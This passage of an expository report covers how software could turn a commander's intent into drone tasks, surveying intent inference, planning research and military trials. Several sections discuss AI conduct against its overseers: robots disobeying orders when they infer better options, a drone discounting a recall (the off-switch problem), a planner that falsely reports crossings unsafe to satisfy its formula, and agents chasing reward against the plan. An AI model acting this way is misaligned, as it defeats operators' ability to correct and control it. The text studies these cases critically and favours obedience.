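The word "until" also has two possible meanings, and few operators would think to specify which they meant. In the standard meaning of U, the ending condition has to come true at some point. Once the drones receive word that the convoy will not use the bridge, their software can work out that the goal has become impossible and report it. Logicians also use a weaker "until", in which the ending condition may never come true. Under this version, drones that film an empty bridge until their batteries run low have fully met the specification.

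A commander who had explained the purpose would have given the translator more to work with. One attempt at writing it down is:

- **Purpose:** G (at(convoy, *x*) → watched(*x*)), for every crossing *x*

In other words, whenever the convoy is at a crossing, a drone is watching that crossing. When the trucks turn towards the ford, the task now changes without a new order. The turn also exposes the conflict with Line Bravo, because no plan satisfies both the purpose and Constraint 2 once the convoy is due at the ford. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a set of formulas true, can prove this and identify the statements that conflict. The message "I cannot watch the ford without passing Line Bravo" is far more useful to an operator than an hour of video of an empty bridge.

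Even this version has a loophole, because the formula is also true if the convoy never reaches a crossing. Unarmed drones can't stop trucks, but a planner whose only goal was to satisfy the formula could keep them away by reporting that both crossings looked unsafe. The designer would have to add that the convoy must get across, that reports must be accurate, and probably several more things that a human scout wouldn't need to be told.

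### Checking the specification and dividing the work

Before anything takes off, software can check that a specification's formulas are well formed, that the objects it names exist, that its constraints don't contradict one another, and that the available vehicles can do the job. A translation can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The reading in which the convoy crosses the bridge and the one in which it crosses the river are both valid and feasible when the order is given, so only someone who knows what the operator meant can choose between them.

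Whether an order is feasible depends on how the translator interprets it. Suppose the watch should last 90 minutes and each of the three drones can spend 35 minutes on station, for a total of 105 camera-minutes. If "watch" means one camera on the bridge at all times, the drones can take turns and have 15 minutes to spare. If it means one camera on the far bank and another on the approach road, they need 180 camera-minutes and the order is impossible. If the translator picks the feasible reading without telling the operator, the plan will pass the check and the operator will wrongly think the far bank is under watch.

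The software then writes a task for each vehicle. Drone 1 might fly to Position A behind the ridge, arrive at three o'clock, point its camera along the deck and leave when Drone 2 takes over. Line Bravo is easy to apply, because every drone gets the same boundary in its autopilot. The limit on detection is harder to divide among the drones. If each drone has a 5 percent chance of being seen, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the three is seen is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. An operator who said "stay unseen" presumably meant the whole group. To keep the group below 5 percent, the software would have to hold each drone to about 1.7 percent, which might rule out the positions with the best view.

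### How well software recovers intent

Tambwekar and colleagues studied the extraction step using the board game Risk. Online participants saw a simplified map of 21 territories where two opponents had already placed their troops, and placed 14 troops of their own. They rated six fixed goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, on a scale from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints, such as needing troops on the Red continent. They then described their strategy in their own words, using 99 words on average. The researchers collected 1,053 examples from 230 people.

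They then trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, to infer the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. The model put each goal into one of five bands and chose up to eight constraints from a list of 190. Since the constraints have no natural order, the training procedure scored the model's list against whichever ordering of the correct answers matched it best. Because the data set was small, the researchers also generated 4,000 artificial combinations of goals and constraints and described them with template sentences.

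For comparison, 114 people recruited online took a tutorial, studied a worked example and interpreted three descriptions each. The researchers removed careless answers, leaving 270. The version of the paper accepted for publication in 2023 also includes ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, which received the same information as the people. The trained model, the people and ChatGPT all interpreted the same 30 descriptions, which the trained model had not seen.

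| Interpreter | Goals correct, of 6 | Constraints correct, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model's lead over both was statistically significant. But the human interpreters were new to the task and had only a few minutes' training, while the model had learned from hundreds of examples of how similar players filled in their answers. A staff officer who had served with the commander would be a fairer comparison. The participants had also rated their goals and constraints before writing, so their descriptions probably echoed the official wording more closely than a real order would.

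The low scores on goals are partly due to the scoring method. Guessing at random among five bands would get 1.2 of the six goals right on average, so the people were not far above chance. As Tambwekar and colleagues suspected, one player's 60 may be another's 90, and no reader can recover the exact number from prose. The scoring also gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring band. Comparing rankings, as Winner and colleagues did, would be more lenient and closer to what a commander cares about, which is whether the subordinate has the priorities in the right order. The constraint scores may be too high, since a slot correctly left blank appears to count as a correct answer.

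GPT-3.5, which came last on constraints, is now several generations old. A current model would very likely read the descriptions better, but it would face the same inconsistent ratings. The paper also found that the model interpreted people's words better when it had their troop placements on the map, and this finding should last longer. When the researchers withheld the placements, accuracy on constraints fell by about three percentage points.

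Averages like these are hard to translate into military risk. An interpreter that averages 5.5 correct constraints out of eight still gets some wrong, and in the bridge order one of those could be the one about Line Bravo. Tambwekar and colleagues did not connect their extracted goals and constraints to a program that plays the game, so it is unknown how often the errors would have led to moves the player rejected.

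*How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch project that took the next step, from extracting a commander's intent to scoring plans against it. An AI system can try out many courses of action in a simulated war game, but it can't pick the best one without a description of what the commander wants, which somebody currently has to program by hand. The project's tool analysed the language and grammar of a freely written intent to find the relevant information. It showed the commander its interpretation as a visual back-brief and converted the intent into a computable measure of effectiveness, a formula that scores how well a simulated outcome serves the intent.

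That formula can change which plan looks best. In an invented example, a planner simulates the convoy's night ten times, and in three of the runs the road to the bridge is blocked and the trucks use the ford. The plan being tested keeps all three drones at the bridge. It scores a perfect 1.0 if the measure is the share of the time that the bridge is watched, but only 0.7 if the measure is the share of the convoy's crossing that a drone watches, which leaves room for a better plan. A translator that picked out "bridge" and missed "convoy" would steer the search towards the wrong plan, and running more simulations would make the result look more reliable without correcting the error.

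Schadd and colleagues showed the tool to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much it understood, and they appreciated being able to check its interpretation. Their surprise is weak evidence of accuracy because it depends on what they had expected, and the researchers describe the measure of effectiveness as only a first step. The visual back-brief may matter more. It partly meets the Naval Postgraduate School's condition, because the commander checks the machine's version of the intent instead of approving the English. How well this check works depends on the picture, since a map with a camera symbol on the bridge would look the same under both meanings of "crossed".

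### The Orchestrator challenge

The largest public attempt to build a translator of this kind is the US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which DIU, General Donovan's group and the Navy launched on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. They asked for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" across vehicles of different makes. The challenge followed Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reported that Replicator had missed an important delivery goal in August, and that the larger problem was making the drones useful to commanders.

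Companies had until 25 January to apply. Breaking Defense reported that those selected had to be ready for the first round of tests within ten days of being told, with harder rounds to follow over six months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported five phases, from software development to real-world testing. Companies that failed a round were eliminated, while any that did well could move directly to a contract.

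The challenge's example commands are more modest than the phrase "commander's intent" suggests. One is to put five craft in "echelon left", a diagonal formation. Another, which Strachan quotes, is to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres and avoid exposure to radar. Both fall within the first three of Holder's seven types, and neither includes a purpose, though later rounds may have required more.

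A third example is harder to formalise than it looks. The vehicles are to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The formula for holding position uses the weaker "until", since a threat may never come. But the command doesn't specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line. A human sentry would raise the alarm and perhaps follow the intruder. The orchestrator needs a default response or a rule for asking, or it will have to guess. It also needs a definition of "threat", which could cover anything from an armed patrol boat to a fishing vessel on an odd course.

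The requirements account for lost contact. According to NextGen Defense, a defence news site, the product must be software only, work with existing vehicles after minimal modification, and keep working without access to cloud computing. The last condition limits the size of the language model, which may have to run on a computer in a truck or a boat. Breaking Defense quotes guidance that the system must give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, an operator who orders vehicles to stop over a dead link should learn immediately that they have not stopped.

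AI Spectrum India, a less authoritative outlet, reported that the challenge's submission requirements also call for converting speech into a universal command format, choosing actions from a "playbook" for each type of vehicle, and keeping detailed logs. If so, the operator would speak freely, a language model would translate the speech into a limited set of commands, and the vehicles would accept only those commands. The model could then err only by choosing a valid command that the operator didn't intend, and investigators could use the logs to find out whether the operator, the translation or the vehicle was at fault.

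OpenAI joined two of the selected teams, but only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's sources in *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal had been successful.

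On the original timetable, the contest should have finished by about August. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced, but according to Newsroom America it would not publish results until the challenge was complete. According to the announcement, the evaluation had focused on whether the software could scale up and work with any vehicle, and whether operators could task, manage and understand the systems. The announcement gave no figures for any of these, or for how often an orchestrator turned a spoken order into the right goals and constraints.

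## Inferring what the order leaves unsaid

Translation software can't extract a reason for Line Bravo that the operator never gave. To act sensibly when the trucks turn towards the ford, a machine has to estimate what the commander would want. It can base that estimate on the commander's past choices, the wording of the order, or a profile of how the commander tends to decide. Each of these gives probabilities, so someone also has to decide how sure the machine must be before it acts on an estimate.

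### Learning preferences from behaviour

Engineers usually represent preferences as a reward function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Few people can write down their own reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from a person's actions by finding scores that would make those actions sensible.

Suppose a commander often chooses between a direct route for a drone and a hidden one that lowers the chance of detection by ten percentage points. The commander always takes the hidden route when it adds 20 minutes, but refuses it when it adds 40. The longest delay this commander would accept for that reduction is therefore somewhere between 20 and 40 minutes. In the usual notation, the reward is R = θ·φ, where φ lists the features of an outcome, such as minutes taken and chance of detection, and θ lists the weight on each. The software can measure φ but has to estimate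 θ.

People make mistakes, so a single choice proves little. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use a common model of a "noisily rational" person, who picks better options more often but not always:

P(o | θ) ∝ exp(Q(o; θ) / β)

Here o is the choice or order, Q is its value to someone with preferences θ, and β is the amount of noise. If one of two options is worth two points more than the other, a person with a β of 1 picks it about 88 percent of the time, and a person with a β of 2 about 73 percent. The model treats mistakes as random, so if a commander always underestimates how long a river crossing takes, the software will learn that error as a preference.

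### Treating the order as evidence

An order is also a choice, because the commander could have said something else. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) modeled this kind of choice as part of a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over what the person might want. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody programs either as a goal.

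When an order o arrives, the robot updates the probability of each possible goal θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | o) = P(o | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum runs over all the goals being considered, so the new probabilities add up to 1. A goal gains probability if people with that goal would often give that order, and loses it if they would usually have said something else.

The same rule works for the reason behind a constraint. Suppose the software considers two equally likely reasons why the operator drew Line Bravo. The line may protect a helicopter corridor, or it may only mark out a search area because nothing beyond it mattered at the time. Suppose also that operators protecting a corridor say "do not pass" nine times in ten, while those only marking out a search area say it three times in ten and otherwise say something like "stay near the bridge". After the operator says "do not pass",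 the probability that the line only marks out a search area falls from 0.5 to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.25.

A language model can supply those likelihoods, which are otherwise hard to obtain. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person plans for both themselves and the assistant, then puts part of the plan into words. For each possible goal, the software computes such plans. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to summarize each plan in the words they used, and the software multiplies this by the likelihood of the person's movements under the same plan. If somebody asks for "the red key" and there are several, the assistant fetches the one that fits where the person seems to be heading. In a simulated puzzle of locked doors and a simulated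 household, it helped people better than GPT-4V, software that took instructions literally, or software that watched only movements. Its inferences came close to those of human raters. But the researchers could list every possible goal in advance, which nobody can do for a commander.

Drones built this way could use the convoy's turn towards the ford as evidence of the watch's purpose, but they would have to exclude their own behaviour. Tan and colleagues point out that an assistant that counts its own stillness as evidence can conclude that nobody needs its help. Similarly, drones that had hovered at the bridge for an hour could take the hovering as a sign that the operator wanted them there.

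A language model might supply the prior too, since its training text contains many accounts of what soldiers do and why. Feldman, Dant and Rosenbluth (2022), in *Ethics, Rules of Engagement, and AI*, prompted GPT-3 repeatedly, mapped the links between its answers, and used such a map to judge whether a subordinate was following a commander's intent. A map of Central America made by a similar method resembled the real one, but there is no reference map for checking a map of conduct under rules of engagement. Such a map would also reflect GPT-3's associations with soldiers in general, which are a weak guide to what a particular commander wants on a particular night.

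An order is also evidence mainly about what its author wants in the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, applies this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. Their software infers the true objective from the written one and the setting its designer had in mind, then plans cautiously in new settings. The operator who gave the bridge order expected the trucks at the bridge, so the order is good evidence about how to watch a bridge but not about what to do at a ford.

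Inference can also make a robot harder to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns building one of two block shapes. With two blocks left, Shape A needs both at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants Shape A and puts a block at the side. That move fits both shapes, so a robot that began with probability b on Shape A can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b starts at 0.2, it rises to only 0.33, and the robot completes Shape B. Putting the block on top instead also leads to Shape B. Whenever b starts below one third, the person cannot prevent the wrong result with either move.

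Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted Shape B could have signalled it by starting on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean Shape A. The two researchers prove that this works from any starting belief, but only for idealised players and for tasks that signalling does not hinder. Unlike the block builder, an operator with a radio can say "no, the other one", but this helps only if the software gives the correction enough weight to override its prior belief.

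Serving several people adds a further difficulty. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that impossibility theorems about voting apply to robots that do this, and that people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. A convoy leader who wanted cover at the ford could exaggerate the danger there. A chain of command reduces this problem because it ranks people's wishes instead of adding them up, as the paper's robot does, but somebody has to give the software the ranking.

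### When inference beats obedience

If a robot can estimate what a person wants, it may sometimes do better by ignoring what the person says. Milli and colleagues worked out when. In their model a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. A blindly obedient robot always carries it out. An inferring robot uses every order so far to estimate θ, and then takes the action that is best under that estimate. They defined the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it earns, on average, over following the order:

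Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct and the person is not perfectly rational, the best inferring robot gains on average. If the person never errs, the best robot always obeys. The gain comes from pooling evidence, since many orders together reveal a person's preferences more clearly than a single order, which may be a mistake. For example, an operator who has sent drones to concealed positions fifty times might, at the end of a long shift, enter a grid reference in the middle of an open field. An obedient drone would fly there, but an inferring one would infer that the reference was probably a slip.

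In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot's advantage grew as it learned, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were already best. The advantage was eventually larger when people made more mistakes, but it took longer to develop because their orders were poorer evidence.

All of this depends on the robot's model containing everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot then obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but it still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

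Line Bravo shows why a missing feature is so damaging. Suppose the drones' model covers how well they can see the convoy, how likely they are to be seen, and how much battery they have left. Once the trucks are at the ford, no sensible weights on those three features explain why an operator would keep the drones back. Milli and colleagues proved that an inferring robot never follows an order that no weights in its model could justify. The software treats the order as a mistake, which its designers built it to correct. A fourth feature for nearby aircraft would make sense of the order, and leaving it out makes the software more confident that the operator is wrong.

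Besides richer models, Milli and colleagues suggest using the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, without a prior. A robot that uses it will follow a person's first order whenever any inferring robot would. Its behavior also stays the same if its designers misjudge β, unlike that of the theoretically optimal robot. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while the software checks how often an estimate from each order alone would have led to the action ordered. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this check raised the reward of robots with missing features and didn't lower the others' reward in the end.

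It would be less reassuring on a battlefield. Ten routine flights might all take place in empty airspace, so the drones would pass the trial even if they had no feature for aircraft. The proofs also concern average reward over decisions that don't affect one another, and a good average can still include a rare collision. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and nothing since suggests that advice is too cautious for armed forces.

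The recall is the most important order here. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, warn that a machine built to maximise expected reward can have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Milli and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the robot's obedience in that game depends on how uncertain it is about the person's preferences and how rational the person is. A drone that has a confident model of its commander and rates its operator as error-prone would discount an order to come home. Designers could avoid this by making the drone obey a recall without inferring the intent behind it.

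### Staying, crossing or asking

The trucks are now heading for the ford, and the three drones are on the near side of Line Bravo. Let p be the probability that the commander would approve of crossing. Suppose that staying scores 0, and crossing scores +10 if the commander would approve and −40 if not. Asking subtracts 2 points for the delay and the risk of a radio transmission, and we assume the answer comes quickly and is correct.

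| Choice | Commander would approve | Commander would object | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | +10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |
| Ask, then do as told | +8 | −2 | 10p − 2 |

Staying scores 0, asking scores 10p − 2, and crossing scores 50p − 40. The drones should therefore stay if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.95, and cross without asking only if it is above 0.95. If they could not ask, they should cross only if p is above 0.8. If the only doubt is the reason for the line, the wording "do not pass" gave a p of 0.25. At that value asking scores 0.5, slightly better than staying at 0 and much better than crossing at −27.5.

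If an enemy jams the radio, the drones can only stay or cross, and the threshold for crossing drops back to a probability p of 0.8 that the commander would approve. Below 0.8, drones that would have asked now stay, and the convoy may cross unwatched even though the commander would have let them go. Between 0.8 and 0.95, drones that would have asked now cross, against the commander's wishes in up to a fifth of cases. The link is most valuable at 0.8, where asking scores 6 and both staying and crossing score 0. If the link is unreliable and p is 0.25, the drones should ask only if the chance of getting a reply is above 80 percent.

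These thresholds follow from the scores, and I-can't-say-why numbers such as −40 are easy to change:

| Assumption | Without a link, cross above | With a link, ask between |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as above | 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.95 |
| Wrong crossing costs 100 | 0.91 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| Wrong crossing costs 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Asking costs 8 | 0.80 | Never better |
| Staying costs 30 if crossing was right | 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

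The last row matters because a score of 0 for staying assumes that leaving the convoy unwatched does no harm. If an ambush at the ford is likely, staying is also risky, and the drones should cross on much weaker evidence. No formula can determine how many points a convoy is worth relative to a helicopter crew, so somebody has to choose the scores before the flight, and those scores will decide much of what the drones do.

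The calculation also turns Line Bravo from a constraint that no plan could break, as it was in the translated order, into a 40-point penalty that a confident enough estimate will outweigh. An army that wants to keep the line as a constraint can remove crossing as an option and use p only to decide between staying and asking.

An error in p does more damage than an error in the scores when the software is overconfident. Drones with no feature for aircraft might put p at 0.97 and cross without calling anyone. If the true figure were 0.25, crossing would have an expected score of −27.5. Requiring the drones to ask does not fully solve this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that in agents built on language models, the model has to interpret even an explicit rule about when to consult a person. A rule such as "ask if in doubt" therefore depends on how well the model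 estimates its own doubt.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The largest military attempt to match a machine's choices to those of a person is in medicine. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched the three-and-a-half-year programme In the Moment. It pays separate teams to measure how people decide, build software that decides the same way, and test whether people trust that software. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the aim as battlefield triage software that shares the "key decision-making attributes" of trusted humans, with a numerical alignment score to help establish how much trust is appropriate.

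The programme deals with triage, or deciding whom to treat first, in cases where competent medics disagree. DARPA (2025) was still asking what the software should align to. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is hurt more badly than the person who tried to stop the theft. With no further guidance, a language model picks the thief to be treated first, but it picks the other patient when its instructions call for a high regard for "moral desert".

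Kitware, one of the companies that build the software, prefers to select an option by arithmetic rather than let the language model choose. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model scores every option on each attribute from 0 to 1, guided by worked examples, and the software picks the option closest to the target person's profile. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.9 for moral desert and 0.2 for favouring the medic's own unit. An option that scores 0.8 and 0.5 is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, from the profile. One that scores 0.4 and 0.2 is 0.5 away, so the software picks the first. A reviewer can inspect the scores, although they are still a language model's estimates, and switching to another medic requires only a new target profile.

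*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how another team built the profiles. Participants took psychological tests and made hard choices in triage scenarios. The researchers turned each person's choices into a probability distribution, because somebody who usually tries to save the most lives won't do so every time. They scored alignment by how much the software's distribution overlapped with the person's. Participants then saw decisions made by anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted those decision-makers.

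In a dry run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute, the number of lives saved or the patients' later quality of life. Cohn and colleagues partly blamed having too few questions, about 12 per attribute when their analysis called for 30 to 50 per scenario. After they made the scenarios clearer, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives saved but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data by a new method, alignment was predictive for both attributes. They devised that method after seeing the weak result, so the finding needs to be confirmed with new participants.

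In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report an evaluation with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. It covered four attributes: how far a medic weighs patients' blame for the situation, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and leaves current patients to search for more. Software designed to match a person's profile did so significantly better than baseline software on all four attributes and on combinations of them. Alignment predicted trust weakly, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so it accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to hand decisions to either the aligned or the baseline software, they chose the aligned version 85 percent of the time.

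That figure equals the target for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the target as raising the preference for aligned over baseline software from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much larger achievement. McVay and colleagues' forced choice supports only the narrower version, because participants could not say they would rather decide for themselves.

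British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from the British defence laboratory Dstl, they reviewed decisions by a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was software, aligned or misaligned with their own attributes. The announcement gave no results.

### Attributes and intent

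Such a profile resembles the "expressives" that Gustavsson and colleagues include in a commander's intent, and it could help the drones. A commander who has always been cautious about collisions would probably score a wrong crossing at worse than −40, and the drones should then require a higher p. But the profile contains nothing about convoys, fords or helicopters. Cohn and colleagues look for traits that stay stable across situations, while the purpose of an operation changes with every order. A cautious commander may order a risky reconnaissance because the convoy has no other way across.

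Two systems can also make the same decision for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies decisions and reasons separately, using advisers that share a participant's decision, the reasons behind it, or both. For example, one drone might stop at Line Bravo because its profile is cautious, and another because the airspace beyond is busy with helicopters. Once the helicopters leave, the second drone has grounds to ask for permission to cross, while the first keeps hovering. A test that compares only their earlier decisions would rate them equally well aligned.

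In the Moment also matches the software to the person who might delegate to it. In a chain of command, that person's preferences should not always decide. An operator may be bolder than the commander, and the law overrides both. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic's belief that some patients deserve care more than others can't lawfully move a badly wounded enemy down the queue, even if software reproduces that belief faithfully. Dstl's example of favouring one's own side avoids the most serious conflict with the law by making the injuries comparable.

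*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that letting a machine make any decision that might arise requires its values to match the person's almost perfectly, but that a capable machine with somewhat different values can be worth using on particular problems. A commander could reasonably let drones with a rough profile choose where to hide near the bridge, but that profile would be a poor basis for letting them decide whether Line Bravo still applies.

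## Planning and replanning within the intent

Once a machine has estimated what the commander wants, it has to work out which drone goes where and when. Military staffs prepare several courses of action, compare them and present them to the commander, who picks one. Planning software works in much the same way: it generates candidate plans, discards any that break a constraint, simulates or scores the rest, and shows a person the results. Once a plan is under way, the software monitors it for signs of failure and prepares another if it finds any.

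### From purpose to plan

The earlier simulation of the convoy's night, with the bridge road blocked in three runs out of ten, can also compare plans before launch. The table shows the plan that keeps all three drones at the bridge alongside two alternatives. Each plan's score is the share of the convoy's crossing that a drone watches.

| Course of action | Trucks use the bridge (7 runs) | Trucks use the ford (3 runs) | Average |
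|---|---|---|---|
| A. All three drones stay at the bridge | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B. Two at the bridge and one by the road fork, cleared to pass Line Bravo if the trucks turn | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| C. One at the bridge and two at the ford from the start | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Plan C scores best, but the software has to discard it because two drones would be beyond Line Bravo. Plan B requires clearance first, so generating it lets the operator know to request that clearance while the radio still works. The operator might still choose Plan A, perhaps because the drone by the fork would hover over the village, which isn't included in the score.

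Every plan depends on assumptions, and the software can monitor an assumption only if it has a sign to look for. Plan A assumes that the trucks are coming to the bridge, so the sign might be headlights on the bridge road by four o'clock. If none appear, the software can repair the plan or make a new one. A repair changes as little as possible, which helps neighbouring units keep track, but repairing Plan A might only rearrange the drones around an empty bridge. To make a sensible new plan, the software must have stored the purpose as well as the original plan.

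### A language model as the planner

Before language models, researchers often built military planners with reinforcement learning. A software agent plays a simulated mission many times, earns points for good results, and gradually favours the behaviour that earns the most points. Training can take days, and the agent may have to start over when the mission changes.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tried a quicker method at the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, excerpts from doctrine, the mission, a terrain description and a list of both sides' units. Within seconds the model returned plans, each with a name, a short rationale and one command for every friendly unit. A person could ask for changes in ordinary words before approving a plan.

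They tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with a mission to cross a river and take an objective on the far side. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and simulated each ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every friendly unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit that was destroyed or went back over a bridge. The text-only version, with no human feedback, outscored the earlier reinforcement-learning agents on average, although the best of those agents had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average over 15 games.

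The language model's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit got a single command at the start and kept to it, while the expert and the older agents could redirect their units throughout. The experiment therefore didn't test replanning, which Goecks and Waytowich present as one of the system's main benefits.

The paper also describes the plans as aligned with the commander's intent, but its only evidence is one example. It shows a plan before and after two rounds of feedback, and the units go where the feedback sent them. Every plan received the same two instructions, which told particular units what to do without giving a purpose. The score measured only performance in the game, so a plan that loses one more friendly unit to destroy two more enemy units gains 10 points, even if the commander mainly wanted to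 avoid losses.

### Orders in words at Airbus and the German Army

Airbus and the German Army have spent several years on ReLeGSim, a simulator in which agents trained by reinforcement learning command companies in battalion-sized engagements. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the agent gives its orders in words. The agent had previously chosen among 58,000 possible actions at every step. The new version wrote a sentence of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125, and scripted subordinates carried it out. An operator could read each order and overwrite it in real time.

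The agent that used sentences needed about 38 percent as many training samples as the older agent to reach a similar result. This comparison overstates its advantage, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the scripts now handled tasks that the older agent had to learn. They also tried teaching the agent to write valid sentences before it saw a battle. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but then couldn't adapt its sentences to what was happening.

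A year later, in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, the team (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) let the operator give the agent a priority in words. They trained a single agent on three priorities, each with its own reward, and the operator could switch between them during a run. The agent moved its companies differently when told to attack as quickly as possible than when told to keep its own losses low. In a related demonstration, an operator took one drone out of a group to fly it separately, and the software rearranged the others to carry on with the mission. At the river, an operator could use this to send one drone after the trucks while the other two covered the bridge.

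Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a machine follows intent, because only the stated priority changed while the situation stayed the same. But the published comparison only shows maps of the companies' movements and doesn't measure how well they served each priority. The agent had also learned just a few fixed phrases, each tied to a reward that engineers had written. It could presumably do little with "stay unseen" until someone wrote a reward for that too. A stronger test would use intents that weren't in the agent's training and ask the officers who wrote them to judge the results, as Shattuck did with battalion commanders.

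By 2025 the team no longer had the agent write its orders in words. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of possible sentences slowed learning and that too many of them were invalid. The agent now picks a unit, then an action, then details such as a destination, and the software hides any option that isn't available.

In the same paper, the team wanted agents to carry out a plan that an officer had drawn on a map, so that simulations would reveal the plan's weak points. They first rewarded the agents for staying near the planned route and penalised them for straying. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code, its parts conflicted, and the agents still pursued points at the expense of the plan. The team then removed every action that would take an agent off the route, and this worked. The result favours making Line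 Bravo a fixed limit over attaching a 40-point penalty to it.

An agent can't show disciplined initiative if it can't leave its route. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can rule out a detour around a threat. They had earlier tried arranging agents in a chain of command, but the lower-level agents struggled to balance following orders with responding to their local situation. The present system tests whether a plan works when agents follow it closely. It measures success, losses and time, so its results give little evidence of whether an agent would know when to depart from the plan. Airbus and the German armed forces are now studying how to connect a large language model to a military simulation, in a project called KITCH.

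### Simulated commanders

Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) went further in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* by leaving the human out. Their system directs a team of simulated ground vehicles. One model turns an overhead picture of the arena into a written description, and a smaller language model uses it to assign each vehicle a task and a next position. The researchers trained the system on decisions from a hand-written set of 11 rules.

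With five vehicles on each side, the system won 83 percent of battles against a rule-based opponent and 80 percent against one trained by reinforcement learning. The best alternative against each opponent won 67 and 72 percent, respectively. Part of the lead could be chance. The researchers ran only ten experiments for each pairing, and the rule-based opponent won 58 percent of battles against itself, though two identical sides should split them evenly. The system also took about 15 seconds to decide, long enough for a vehicle at top speed to cross the 30-metre arena.

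This "commander" has no superior to give it orders. It receives a picture and its goal never changes. Because the goal is fixed and the tests measured winning, survival and speed, they can't show whether it would serve a person's intent.

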